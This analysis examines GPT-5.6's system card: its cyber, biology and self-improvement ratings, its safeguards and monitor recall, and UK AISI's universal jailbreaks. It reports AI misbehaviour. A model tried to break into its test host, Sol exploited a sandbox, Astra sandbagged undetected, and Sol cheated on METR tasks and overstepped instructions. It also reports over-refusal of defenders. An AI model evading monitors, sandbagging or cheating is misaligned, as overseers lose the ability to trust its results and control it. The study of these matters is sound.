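The case for Critical is weaker but not absurd. Sol developed working zero-day exploits in real systems, some with serious consequences. But it solved about a tenth of FrontierCyber and none of the Elite challenges, and it produced no complete attack on the hardened software in VulnLMP. It is hard to describe these results as exploits of every severity in "many" critical systems. As for the other route to Critical, Sol's best results on whole networks came against weak defences.

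Mowshowitz accepted that Sol did not meet OpenAI's threshold for a Critical rating, but thought the threshold was a little too high. He also raised the possibility that OpenAI was trying hard to avoid a Critical rating, because by his reading Anthropic's Mythos could do what the definition describes. OpenAI has an interest in a lower rating, because its rules call for a halt to development at Critical, but in August it announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra.

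The Zero Energy results, which came five months after the rating, support it. They show a difference between Sol and the later model that worried OpenAI, on a range OpenAI did not design. The Hugging Face intrusion is the strongest evidence against the rating, though a different model carried out most of it.

### Does Sol help defenders more than attackers?

OpenAI justified selling Sol widely by arguing that the model was better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, so defenders would have time to repair their systems. A defender who finds a flaw can fix it without building a full attack, while an attacker still needs a working exploit, a way in, and usually several more steps before doing any damage. A model that is good at finding flaws but unreliable at the later steps is therefore more useful to defenders. OpenAI also designed its safeguards so that an attacker who gets help with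 one step should still meet obstacles at the next.

Mowshowitz found this persuasive if the safeguards could tell defensive work from offensive work. In that case, he argued, the world would probably be safer the sooner Sol came out. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, judged in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that the most capable models had so far mainly helped cybersecurity, citing a large increase in the number of serious flaws that people were reporting and fixing. But it thought this was probably because OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to the models' strongest hacking abilities. That is better evidence for controlled access than for selling the same abilities to everyone.

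OpenAI wrote that Sol was better at "finding and fixing" flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, but the six cyber tests it lists measure finding and exploiting flaws, not fixing them. Sol is a strong programmer, so it may well be good at fixing them too, but a fix also has to reach the people who use the software.

In one of Irregular's cases, Sol's task was to escape from a sandbox. It noticed that the sandbox's developers had just published a fix to their code, worked out that the installed version still had the flaw, and completed an exploit five hours after the fix appeared. Users received the corrected version four days after the fix was published. The defenders had done everything right, but Sol had used their fix to locate the flaw and had an exploit more than three days before users were protected.

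OpenAI's argument is also about hardened targets, but many organisations' systems are not hardened. A small firm with old software and no security staff has a network similar to those Sol could take over in UK AISI's simulation. The firm is also unlikely to have anyone who would use Sol to look for flaws. A model could therefore help attackers more than defenders at a small organisation such as a dentist's office, even if it helps defenders more at a browser company.

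Less skilled attackers may gain the most. The security firm Trail of Bits used GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of the previous model for security work, to test zlib, a widely used data compression program. In a day, the model built a system that would have taken a skilled researcher weeks. The system was for fuzzing zlib, which means feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. The firm was working as a defender and reported what it found, but its *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) concluded that the expertise barrier for most attackers was "gone", at least for this kind of search. OpenAI restricted access to that model, so the conclusion applies fully only once attackers can get something similar.

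They may not have to wait long for a comparable open-weight model, which anyone could download, run privately and strip of its safeguards. In July, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Kimi K3, whose developer planned to publish its weights that month, completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, well short of Sol's 7. Epoch AI noted that Sol and Mythos were such large advances that the past gap might be a poor guide to how soon open models would match them.

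Meanwhile, some defenders could not make full use of the time they had. Frontier models were refusing many defenders' requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). This was partly why OpenAI was offering them GPT-5.6-Cyber. It announced the model in August in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, only a month after writing that the window "may narrow".

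On balance, OpenAI's argument about Sol was sound in the summer of 2026 for organisations that could act on what the model found. Other organisations got little protection. The argument also depended on Sol being weak at exploiting vulnerabilities, a weakness that OpenAI's next models largely overcame.

### Did the benchmarks foretell a real attack?

On 22 July, the day after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Epoch AI argued that existing tests had already given reason to expect that frontier models with their safeguards off could carry out such an attack, though nobody could have predicted the details. The intrusion combined at least three previously unknown flaws. In earlier tests, models had already found new flaws (FrontierCyber), built exploits (ExploitBench and ExploitGym) and joined many steps together (UK AISI's ranges). On Epoch AI's own index of hacking ability, which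 combines several tests, Mythos and Sol scored far above the earlier trend.

Epoch AI said Sol could "consistently" take over a test network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which is a generous description of 7 successes in 10 attempts. Irregular, which used tests closer to real products, found Sol only slightly better than GPT-5.5. AISI had said in May that its results did not show how these abilities would work against defended systems in the real world.

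Still, the institute had also reported in May that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and that the newest models were ahead of that pace. Those figures were a better guide to what happened in July than OpenAI's summary, which said that Sol and Terra could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets on their own.

The tests were a much poorer guide to whether a model would attack a real company without being told to, because in every test described here, the tester had asked for an attack. There had been one warning outside these tests. Epoch AI recalled that UK AISI once accidentally gave a model an impossible hacking challenge, and the model tried to get into the system running the test.

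## What stops people from misusing GPT-5.6?

OpenAI used several safeguards against misuse of GPT-5.6 because it did not expect any single one to stop a determined attacker. It trained the models to refuse harmful requests, added automatic checks on their answers, acted against suspicious accounts and limited some abilities to vetted users.

OpenAI designed the safeguards on the assumption that a serious attack takes many steps. It planned for three kinds of catastrophic hacking: a break-in at industrial control systems, a flaw that lets malicious software spread by itself through widely used systems, and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banks. It reasoned that a model would really help with such an attack only over dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and that the safeguards could intervene at any of them. For biological weapons, it likewise expected an attacker to need repeated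 help with troubleshooting. It also wanted to prevent less ambitious attacks, in which people with moderate skills and little money try the same methods on many poorly protected targets.

### Refusal training

The first safeguard is the models' own refusals. OpenAI's cybersecurity rules are fairly permissive. Users may ask for lessons, debugging or help finding flaws in code, as long as a person leads the search. The rules forbid advanced malware, as well as long automated searches for flaws and chained exploits against other people's live systems.

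OpenAI tested the models' refusals with the other safeguards switched off. These are the shares of responses that kept to its rules or, in the last row, that did not refuse a harmless request:

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, prompts from real use | 98.1% | 98.7% | 98.6% | 92.8% |
| Cybersecurity, artificial prompts | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Biology, most dangerous requests | 94.3% | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.8% |
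| Biology, dual-use requests | 91.1% | 91.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| Biology, harmless requests answered | 98.9% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 91.7% |

Dual-use requests are ones that could serve either research or a weapon. Sol did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on the dangerous biology requests, but it refused only about 1% of the harmless ones, compared with 8% for GPT-5.5. These changes may be connected, because a model that refuses less will usually let a few more bad requests through. The August version of Sol scored 95.4% and 94.5% on the two dangerous categories, about the same as GPT-5.5 or better.

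Refusal training is also the layer that jailbreaks attack most directly. In another OpenAI test, simulated attackers adapted their tactics over a whole conversation. Sol resisted them about as well as GPT-5.5 did, so any improvement in resistance to jailbreaks had to come mainly from the other safeguards.

### Classifiers and the two-stage monitor

For Sol and Terra, OpenAI added a check that runs while the model is still writing. A language model produces each token by calculating large sets of internal numbers called activations. An activation classifier looks for patterns in these numbers that suggest harmful content is coming. If it finds one, the system stops sending the answer to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either resumes the answer or ends it.

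This could catch some requests that a text filter would miss. An attacker can disguise a question with code words or a fictional setting, but the model still has to process the question's meaning to answer it, and that may leave traces in its activations. OpenAI has to train a new classifier for each model because the patterns differ. Luna has no such classifier, although OpenAI rated it High in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had matched the safeguards to each model's abilities.

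All three models also have a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier first checks whether a message concerns biology or cybersecurity. If it does, the message goes to a second model, which reasons about the response, assigns it to a risk category and blocks it if the risk is high. Most conversations never reach the second model, which presumably keeps cost and delay down. The monitor is stricter than the refusal training. For users without special access, it also restricts large-scale automated searches for flaws and some help with laboratory work, such as scaling up a restricted process.

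OpenAI measured the monitor's recall, the share of risky cases it flags, on examples chosen to be difficult. Some came from real use, some from OpenAI's own investigations, and the rest were artificial.

| Subject | Overall | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 94.8% | 87.7% | 89.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 80.6% | 74.9% | 79.8% |

So the monitor missed about 1 in 20 hard biology cases and 1 in 5 hard cyber cases. Its recall should be higher on everyday misuse, since obvious requests are easier to spot. But recall doesn't account for false alarms, so a monitor that blocked every message would score 100%. OpenAI did not publish the matching figure for false alarms.

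### Accounts and vetted users

OpenAI also looks for patterns across a user's messages. If an account passes a set level of risky activity, OpenAI may run a more thorough automated review and in some cases have a person review it. Repeated attempts to chain exploits can count against a user even when each request could have been innocent. OpenAI may then watch the account more closely, block more of its requests, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban the account.

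Stopping misuse is harder when people use GPT-5.6 through another company's app, because all their requests can arrive under one customer's account. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a help page for developers, asks such companies to give each user a separate identifier. OpenAI can then cut off just the user who appears to be planning an attack, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole company may temporarily lose access to the model. Companies can appeal if they need access back before a seven-day restriction ends.

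Trusted access gives people with a legitimate need more help than the public gets. OpenAI ran one programme for biology, open to vetted organisations, and another for cybersecurity, open to individuals as well. Members of the cyber programme may work only on systems they own or have explicit authorisation to test. In July OpenAI said both programmes kept monitoring in place and still barred the most dangerous kinds of help.

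None of these safeguards would constrain someone who stole the models' weights and ran them privately. OpenAI therefore restricts access to the weights and monitors for attempts to copy them, though it disclosed little about how.

### How repeated checks add up

A monitor that misses about a fifth of the hard cyber cases may still be useful if an attacker has to get past it repeatedly. Suppose an attack takes three steps, each with a 19.4% chance of getting past the monitor, and success at one step doesn't change the odds at the next. The chance that all three succeed at the first attempt is 0.194 × 0.194 × 0.194, or about 0.7%.

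But an attacker can try again after a failure. At the same rate, each step would take about five attempts on average, so three steps would take about 15, and the monitor would flag roughly 12 of them. Those flags would give OpenAI a good deal of evidence for restricting the account. So the monitor and account enforcement work better together than either would alone, as long as a banned attacker can't open a new account.

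The weak part of this calculation is the assumption of independence, which OpenAI's figures suggest is wrong even without a jailbreak. On cybersecurity, the monitor missed 25.1% of risky prompts and 20.2% of risky responses. If those misses were independent and came from the same conversations, only about 5% of conversations would escape both checks, but the overall miss rate was 19.4%. A request that is hard to recognise as dangerous probably tends to get an answer that is hard to recognise too.

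A universal jailbreak removes almost all of the independence between the steps of an attack. If it works on the first step, it will very likely work on the rest, so the chance of completing the attack is close to the chance of finding the jailbreak. The monitor may also flag nothing, which leaves little basis for enforcement against the account. This is why OpenAI concentrated on universal jailbreaks and worried less about ones that work for a single request.

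### The jailbreak tests

OpenAI searched automatically for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, of computing on one Nvidia A100 AI chip. It then tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks on which the attacker had to keep getting past the safeguards over hundreds of tool calls.

With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced its skill. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded 10.0% of the time, which fell to 0% after OpenAI strengthened them. That is a good result against one known attack, but it doesn't show how well the safeguards would stop an attack the search had missed.

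Outside testers also found jailbreaks. OpenAI said that before launch it had dealt with everything the four private red-teaming organisations found. UK AISI's results were more worrying because it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model work through long tasks, such as discovering flaws and developing exploits, apparently without making it less capable. Even after OpenAI's fixes, UK AISI expected further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks.

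The previous model, GPT-5.5, had much the same problem. UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for it in six hours, according to The Decoder, and then couldn't check OpenAI's final fix because of a configuration problem. GPT-5.6 had new classifiers and far more testing, but a specialist team could still get around its safeguards in a similar amount of time.

UK AISI could see the exact wording of the monitor's policy, the monitor's chain of thought, and immediate feedback on how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. A criminal wouldn't have this help and would probably need longer. But far more people can attack a public product than work at a government institute, and they don't have to report what they find. If one of them shares a working jailbreak, someone who could never have developed it can copy it.

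### Was the protection sufficient?

OpenAI concluded that its safeguards met the Preparedness Framework's requirement for releasing a model rated High. It also wrote that even if an attacker completed one step, the safeguards "will still stop the model from allowing severe harm".

UK AISI's findings make that second statement hard to accept as written. Its jailbreaks kept working through long tasks, where the repeated checks should have been most effective. OpenAI thought it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model, and said its testing had the more modest aim of ensuring that an attacker would have to spend considerable time and effort to find one. Hours of work by experts with inside information is not much effort, at least for a government or a well-funded criminal group.

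The broader conclusion is easier to defend because it does not depend on the safeguards alone. OpenAI sets a very high threshold for severe harm, and Sol could not complete attacks on well-protected targets by itself, so an attacker who jailbroke it would still have had to do much of the work. But this means that part of the protection comes from the model's limits, which are less protection for a small company with an insecure network.

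The evidence that the safeguards are sufficient is probably stronger for biology. The monitor's recall was higher there, and OpenAI reported no universal biology jailbreaks from UK AISI, though it didn't say how hard the institute had looked for them. To prepare for a future Critical model, OpenAI also tested the monitor on prompts from people attempting six tasks related to more advanced biological threats. Its recall was 93.5%.

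When OpenAI's leaders made the decision, they had an internal report on the safeguards with details the company withheld from the public because they might help attackers. On the published evidence, GPT-5.6's safeguards would stop most casual misuse and slow down a capable attacker, but they could not be relied on to stop a skilled team from using Sol for hacking.

### Gore, self-harm and other harmful content

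Most harmful requests to a chatbot don't involve catastrophic risk. OpenAI tests these separately, with difficult examples and without the additional safeguards. Sol did about as well as earlier models in most categories. The main exception was gore, where 70.8% of Sol's responses followed the policy, compared with 80.0% for GPT-5.5, 60.0% for Terra and 58.5% for Luna. The gore policy covers needlessly graphic descriptions. Help with committing violence falls under another category, where Sol's score barely changed.

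The self-harm results matter more. In long simulated conversations, 85.6% of Sol's replies followed the policy, compared with 86.8% for GPT-5.5 and 97.7% for GPT-5.4. Sol broke the policy about six times as often as GPT-5.4, though most of the decline had already happened with GPT-5.5. Terra, a smaller model than Sol, did better, at 94.7%. Sol improved on GPT-5.5 in two related tests, rising from 82.0% to 99.1% for conversations about mental health and from 91.5% to 95.3% for discouraging emotional reliance.

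OpenAI also replayed a sample of real ChatGPT conversations and had Sol write the final reply. This gives a better idea of how often ordinary users would see a bad answer. Overall, Sol broke the content rules about as often as GPT-5.5. Forbidden sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, while harmful replies about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%.

For the August models, OpenAI published its first tests of how its models behave with teenagers. Sol scored 80.8% on eating disorders, compared with 63.5% for the latest GPT-5.5 Instant, but OpenAI reported that none of the differences in these tests were statistically significant.

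### The cost to legitimate users

OpenAI said that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more "potentially harmful activity" than those of earlier models. If the comparison covers similar traffic, the earlier safeguards would have let through about nine in ten of the requests that Sol's blocked. Some of those requests were surely attacks, but others came from people doing their jobs, and OpenAI published no estimate of how many.

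Even an accurate monitor can block mostly legitimate requests if attackers are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 cybersecurity requests were malicious, a monitor that caught 80% of those and wrongly blocked 1% of the rest would stop 80 malicious requests and 999 legitimate ones. These numbers are invented, but they show why the missing false-alarm rate matters.

When Sol's safeguards blocked a request, ChatGPT and Codex users could retry it on a less capable model. That is a reasonable remedy for a student with a question about encryption, but less useful to a security team in the middle of an attack. Hugging Face had this problem in July, when US models' safeguards hindered its work and it turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026)).

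OpenAI said it would start with conservative safeguards and relax them as it learned from real use. Starting conservatively was sensible while UK AISI was still finding jailbreaks, but the extra blocking most affected people who asked openly, because a criminal with a universal jailbreak could avoid it.

### GPT-5.6-Cyber and Daybreak

On 10 August, OpenAI gave vetted defenders two ways to get more help through a programme called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue offers Sol without the system-level blocking and suits most defensive work, such as checking code for flaws or responding to a break-in. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol with further training in finding zero-days and developing exploits.

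Both tiers are for approved people and organisations doing authorised work, and approval for Blue does not give access to Red. AWS's *Daybreak Red* lists GPT-5.6-Cyber as available to eligible customers of Amazon's Bedrock service from 12 August. Axios reported that OpenAI also let companies such as IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco build the programme's models into their own security products and services. Firms without their own security researchers could therefore get some of the benefit.

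OpenAI measured how often each model completed requests for advanced work such as chaining exploits or getting around a login:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| Sol, public version | 1.5% |
| Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

GPT-5.6-Cyber thus failed to complete only 5% of the requests, while the cyber version of the previous model failed to complete 43%. Removing the system-level blocking from Sol made almost no difference, because Sol itself refused nearly every request in this test. Refusal training provided most of the protection against open requests of this kind. The other safeguards matter more when a jailbreak has got past that training.

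One of OpenAI's published examples shows how much Daybreak Red depends on vetting. It is a request for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in to websites. GPT-5.6-Cyber helped, and the other three refused. A professional might use such a tool to test a company's defences, but a thief could use it to take over people's accounts.

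GPT-5.6-Cyber also found serious flaws in real software, including two in Chrome's V8 engine that an attacker could combine. The first could make V8 skip a safety check and treat an undefined value as a very large number. A program that used this number as a position in a list could read or overwrite memory outside the list. The second could let an attacker escape the protected area where V8 keeps its data. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) described this as an escape from the browser's sandbox, but OpenAI claims only an escape from V8's inner sandbox, which leaves Chrome's outer one in place. OpenAI reported the flaws to Google, which issued a fix.

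OpenAI also listed at least five flaws in a popular mobile operating system, three critical ones in a widely used database and more than 400 in an operating system's kernel. It did not name the products because it was still working with partners to report and fix the flaws, so outsiders could not yet check the claims. The kernel's maintainers also have the work of confirming and repairing each flaw.

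GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialist model, did worse than ordinary Sol in a test of finding flaws and writing them up. OpenAI attributed this to its shorter, less detailed reports. This is a drawback for defenders because maintainers need clear reports to fix flaws. Sol with Daybreak Blue also did best on ExploitBench under the standard limit of 300 turns, and used fewer tokens. The gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns. The Next Web concluded that GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at the narrow offensive task but not at every task around it, which fits OpenAI's advice that most defenders start with Blue.

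With most of the refusals gone, a stolen Daybreak account would be valuable to an attacker. From 1 September, OpenAI required individual members to use hardware security keys, which are physical devices that confirm a login. It also urged members to run the models in isolated environments and have a second automatic check review risky actions, because the models could do damage by mistake as well as through misuse. By late November, OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated Critical. Customers had to register their network addresses before using it.

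## Could GPT-5.6 help make biological weapons or automate AI research?

As a precaution, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as able to give a beginner meaningful help with a known biological weapon, though nobody had shown directly that they could. It rated the models below High in AI self-improvement, the remaining category in its Preparedness Framework, although it also said Sol had greatly sped up the company's own work.

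### What High and Critical mean in biology

To be rated High, a model must give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with known threats. "Counterfactual" means beyond what they could have done with the tools available in 2021, so help that an older chatbot already offers still counts.

A model can reach Critical in two ways. It might enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the agents in US health authorities' most serious class. Or it might use connected laboratory equipment to produce a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human help. At this level, OpenAI worries about an attack that could kill millions of people. OpenAI also uses its biology tests to rate chemical capability, because it thinks biological threats could be more severe.

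### The four tests for High

OpenAI assumes that a novice's main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work and seldom write down. Its four automated tests ask written questions about this kind of knowledge. OpenAI reported these results:

| Test | Questions | Best GPT-5.6 score | Expert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 | 55.5% (Sol) | 31% |
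| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 43.5% (Sol) | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 84.1% (Terra) | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 48.0% (Sol) | 36.4% |

For the tacit knowledge test, the threshold is the score from always choosing the experts' most common answer. For the other tests, it is roughly the score that only the top fifth of experts reached.

GPT-5.6 passed three of the four tests. The virology result is the most convincing. Sol scored more than twice the average of the 36 experts who took the test, and guessing would rarely have worked because an answer earned credit only if it selected every true statement and no false ones.

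Terra's pass on tacit knowledge is much less secure. Terra cleared the threshold by the equivalent of about two and a half questions, and OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers so that the score would not understate what a cautious model knows. The score is therefore an upper limit, since a model that refused every question would get 100%. The same adjustment raised GPT-5.4's score from 65% to 83.8%.

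OpenAI also suspects that the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench are saturated, so they can no longer distinguish between strong models. Sol scored lower than GPT-5.5 on both. A saturated test can still show that a model has passed a threshold, but not whether it is more dangerous than the last one. Saturation is a less obvious explanation for the lower score on TroubleshootingBench, because Sol got fewer than half the questions right. Some of the questions it got wrong may be flawed, or Sol may be no better than GPT-5.5 at this kind of problem. With 156 questions, chance alone can also move a score by several points.

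Sol's one failure, on ProtocolQA, is odd because that test covers well-known published procedures, and Sol beat the expert threshold on TroubleshootingBench, which covers procedures that scientists had never put online. The thresholds came from different groups of 19 and 12 scientists, so it would be unwise to conclude much from either one.

The four tests compare a model's answers with those of experts. None involves a novice, although the High definition depends on what a novice could do with the answers. Studies of people working in a real laboratory, with and without a model's help, address that question more directly. OpenAI considered earlier studies of this kind and said that new ones might change its rating. Until then, High is the sensible choice, because a rating that is too low could do far more harm than one that is too high.

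### The Critical tests and SecureBio's assessment

To check whether Sol reached the Critical level, OpenAI ran three tests of biological design, which it considers an important obstacle to creating a new pathogen. Sol passed none of them. It came fairly close on one, scoring 0.529 against a threshold of 0.600, almost the same as GPT-5.5's 0.528. On the others it scored 7.6% against a threshold of 30%, and 13.7% against a threshold of 90%.

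These results are better evidence about new threats than about known ones. The second route to Critical includes making a regulated agent without human help, which would not require a new design, so OpenAI had to rely more on red teaming and outside testing for that route.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, tested Sol before its release with OpenAI's biology filters switched off, and also tested a version without trained refusals. In the resulting *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests, and every earlier model on three of them. The largest gain over GPT-5.5 was about nine percentage points, on questions about topics that only a handful of specialists know. Sol improved less on longer tasks that it had to carry out as an agent. On one of these, reproducing published AI tools for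 biology, the version without refusals scored 85%, compared with 82% for GPT-5.5.

SecureBio concluded that Sol could meaningfully help experts with dual-use work, though people still had to make up for its poor judgement. According to OpenAI's summary, the experts who could benefit included laboratory scientists with little computing experience. Because the finding is about experts, it doesn't show whether Sol can help a novice. It also doesn't meet the Critical definition, which requires a highly dangerous new threat or a process that needs no people.

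After the preview began, SecureBio also tested Sol's biology safeguards. Sol answered 99% of harmless prompts correctly but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%. OpenAI's own result was much more favourable, with its monitor catching 94.8% of hard biology cases. The two tests used different prompts and possibly different definitions of a dangerous request, and OpenAI kept strengthening its safeguards during the preview. Still, SecureBio's result is a reason to be less confident in the biology safeguards than OpenAI's figures alone would suggest.

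Mowshowitz agreed that High was probably the right rating, but thought the models were getting closer to Critical. OpenAI gave the August versions of Sol and Luna the same ratings as the July ones in both biology and AI self-improvement.

### How OpenAI tests for automated AI research

A model is High in self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. This effect on a whole organisation is hard to measure with a benchmark.

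OpenAI introduced a new set of tests with GPT-5.6. One of the old tests was becoming saturated, and another contained problems that no model could have solved under the test conditions. The new set has five parts:

- **Research debugging.** The model looks for 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. The test also includes six tasks in which the model must notice misbehaviour by an AI model, or a faulty training environment, without being told what to look for.
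- **Kernel writing.** Kernels are low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. The model must write correct ones for OpenAI's own hardware and make them faster than a baseline.
- **Small-model training.** The model gets one Nvidia H100 chip and tries to reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set standard.
- **Post-training.** The model has five hours and one H100 to improve a small open model that has had only its initial training. It chooses the data and the training method itself.
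- **MLE-Bench Revised.** The model enters 72 machine-learning competitions, and may submit up to three solutions to each to see how they score.

In the small-model test, the score is the share of the baseline training time that a solution saves, so 100% is impossible. The best human solution scores 72.38%. If the baseline took 100 minutes, that solution would take about 28, making it about 3.6 times as fast.

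The post-training score measures how far the tested model closes the gap between the untuned open model and its developer's finished version. If the untuned model scores 20 on a maths test and the finished version scores 60, Sol would score 0.75 for raising the untuned model to 50, because it closed 30 of the 40 points. The score cannot go above 1, so the test would not show whether a model had become better at this work than the human developers. A model caught cheating, for example by training on the test's answers, scores 0.

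OpenAI published the models' scores on these tests only in charts. It wrote that Sol and Terra were meaningfully better than GPT-5.5 at debugging, substantially better at training small models, and ahead of it at post-training. Sol also did well at writing kernels, which it had already done to help cut OpenAI's operating costs. OpenAI did not describe how the models compared on MLE-Bench Revised.

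### Why OpenAI rated Sol below High

OpenAI based the rating on weaknesses it saw in these tests. Sol solved only some of the debugging problems. It could improve a small training run, but this did not show that it could design and operate the far larger runs that produce frontier models. In post-training, it often relied on a few strategies, and at higher effort it sometimes focused too narrowly on the score.

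OpenAI nevertheless wrote, in a passage Mowshowitz quoted, that it had used Sol to "significantly accelerate our development process". The two statements are compatible, because a tool can save researchers a lot of time without helping each of them as much as their own skilled engineer would.

But the published results don't establish that Sol fell short of that standard. OpenAI mostly compared Sol with GPT-5.5, but the definition uses 2024 as its baseline, so all the improvements since then should be counted together. The results also don't include a score for a mid-career engineer. OpenAI's researchers had solved all 41 bugs between them, but a single engineer would probably have failed on some. OpenAI's written account gives no threshold for High on any of the five tests, although it gives one for biology.

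In September, OpenAI released more relevant figures, on how its researchers use AI. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" of effort for every human workday. OpenAI also said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction.

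These figures make the "below High" rating look less secure, but they don't overturn it. They measure agents' effort, not the value of what the agents produced, and by August OpenAI was also working with Astra, so Sol was not responsible for all of that effort. Use was also uneven, with the median researcher spending more than $600 a day on computing for agents and those at the 90th percentile spending more than $7,000. A few heavy users could account for much of the total, whereas the High definition refers to every researcher.

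The self-improvement rating made little practical difference to GPT-5.6, because the models' High ratings in other categories already required the same security controls. A High rating in self-improvement would have mattered more as a warning. OpenAI describes High as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and says the company should have made significant progress on safety research and security by then.

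### What can a failed test rule out?

OpenAI's test results are only a lower bound on the model's abilities, because a model may fail when the tester doesn't bring out an ability it has. A success is therefore stronger evidence that a model has an ability than a failure is that it lacks one.

Better tools might raise a score from 0.529 to 0.600, but they are unlikely to raise one from 13.7% to 90%. OpenAI's decision not to rate Sol Critical in biology is therefore reasonably secure, because Sol fell far short on two of the three tests. Its decision not to rate Sol High in self-improvement is harder to judge without threshold scores.

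Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI's rules call for tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, but refusals still affected the tacit knowledge results. This makes SecureBio's tests on a version without trained refusals useful.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Apollo Research gave Sol an incentive to answer questions incorrectly, and its accuracy did not drop. That is reassuring about Sol, but sandbagging may become harder to rule out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra could underperform in tests undetected when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. OpenAI did not report that Astra did this on its own initiative. If a later model did, a low score would be weak evidence about its abilities.

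### Are the thresholds too high?

Critics have focused on the Critical threshold for self-improvement, at which OpenAI's rules call for a halt. A model reaches it by being a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for "several months". OpenAI gives the example of a generation in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

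A LessWrong post from May 2026, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argued that this is too late. If "several months" means six, OpenAI could make two and a half years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before it had to stop (the post rounds this up to about three). Anthropic had used a threshold of twice the normal pace, compared with OpenAI's five times. The post also argued that nobody could tell when a model had reached the threshold, because OpenAI had not defined "generation", "several months" or a superhuman researcher.

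Both objections are reasonable, but fixing one makes the other worse. The post cites an estimate of progress in training efficiency whose upper end is about three times its lower end. With that much uncertainty, a doubling of the pace would be even harder to confirm than a fivefold increase, so an earlier warning would probably have to come from a different measure.

The post proposes that OpenAI stop when an independent body finds that a model's time horizon has reached two months. The time horizon, a measure used by METR, is the length of task that a model completes half the time. This limit would be clearer than OpenAI's wording, but METR could not get a reliable time horizon for Sol because the model cheated so often. A precise limit is of little use if the measurement depends heavily on how the tester counts cheating.

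The post also complained that no outside evaluator had checked OpenAI's self-improvement rating for GPT-5.5. OpenAI partly remedied this with GPT-5.6, for which METR judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. But full automation is the standard for Critical, so only OpenAI's own assessment supports the claim that Sol was below High.

Some of these complaints predate the current rules. When OpenAI published the first version of its framework, Mowshowitz welcomed it in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* but thought the Critical thresholds were too high, along with the High threshold for autonomy, which then included self-improvement. When OpenAI changed its tests again for GPT-5.6, he wrote that "the goalposts keep moving". OpenAI had good reasons to replace the tests, and it ran GPT-5.5 on the new ones so that readers could compare the two models. But the changes make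 it harder to compare models over several generations, and those comparisons would reveal a gradual acceleration.

OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was updating the framework after Astra neared the Critical threshold for hacking. By September, OpenAI aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but acknowledged that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full self-improvement.

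## How often does GPT-5.6 Sol cheat or overstep its instructions?

METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. METR (2026) published this finding on 26 June, the day the limited preview opened. Serious overstepping was much rarer in simulated coding work based on OpenAI's own use. The most common kind occurred in roughly 1 in 400 turns, which was more often than with GPT-5.5. A turn is everything the model does between one user message and the next.

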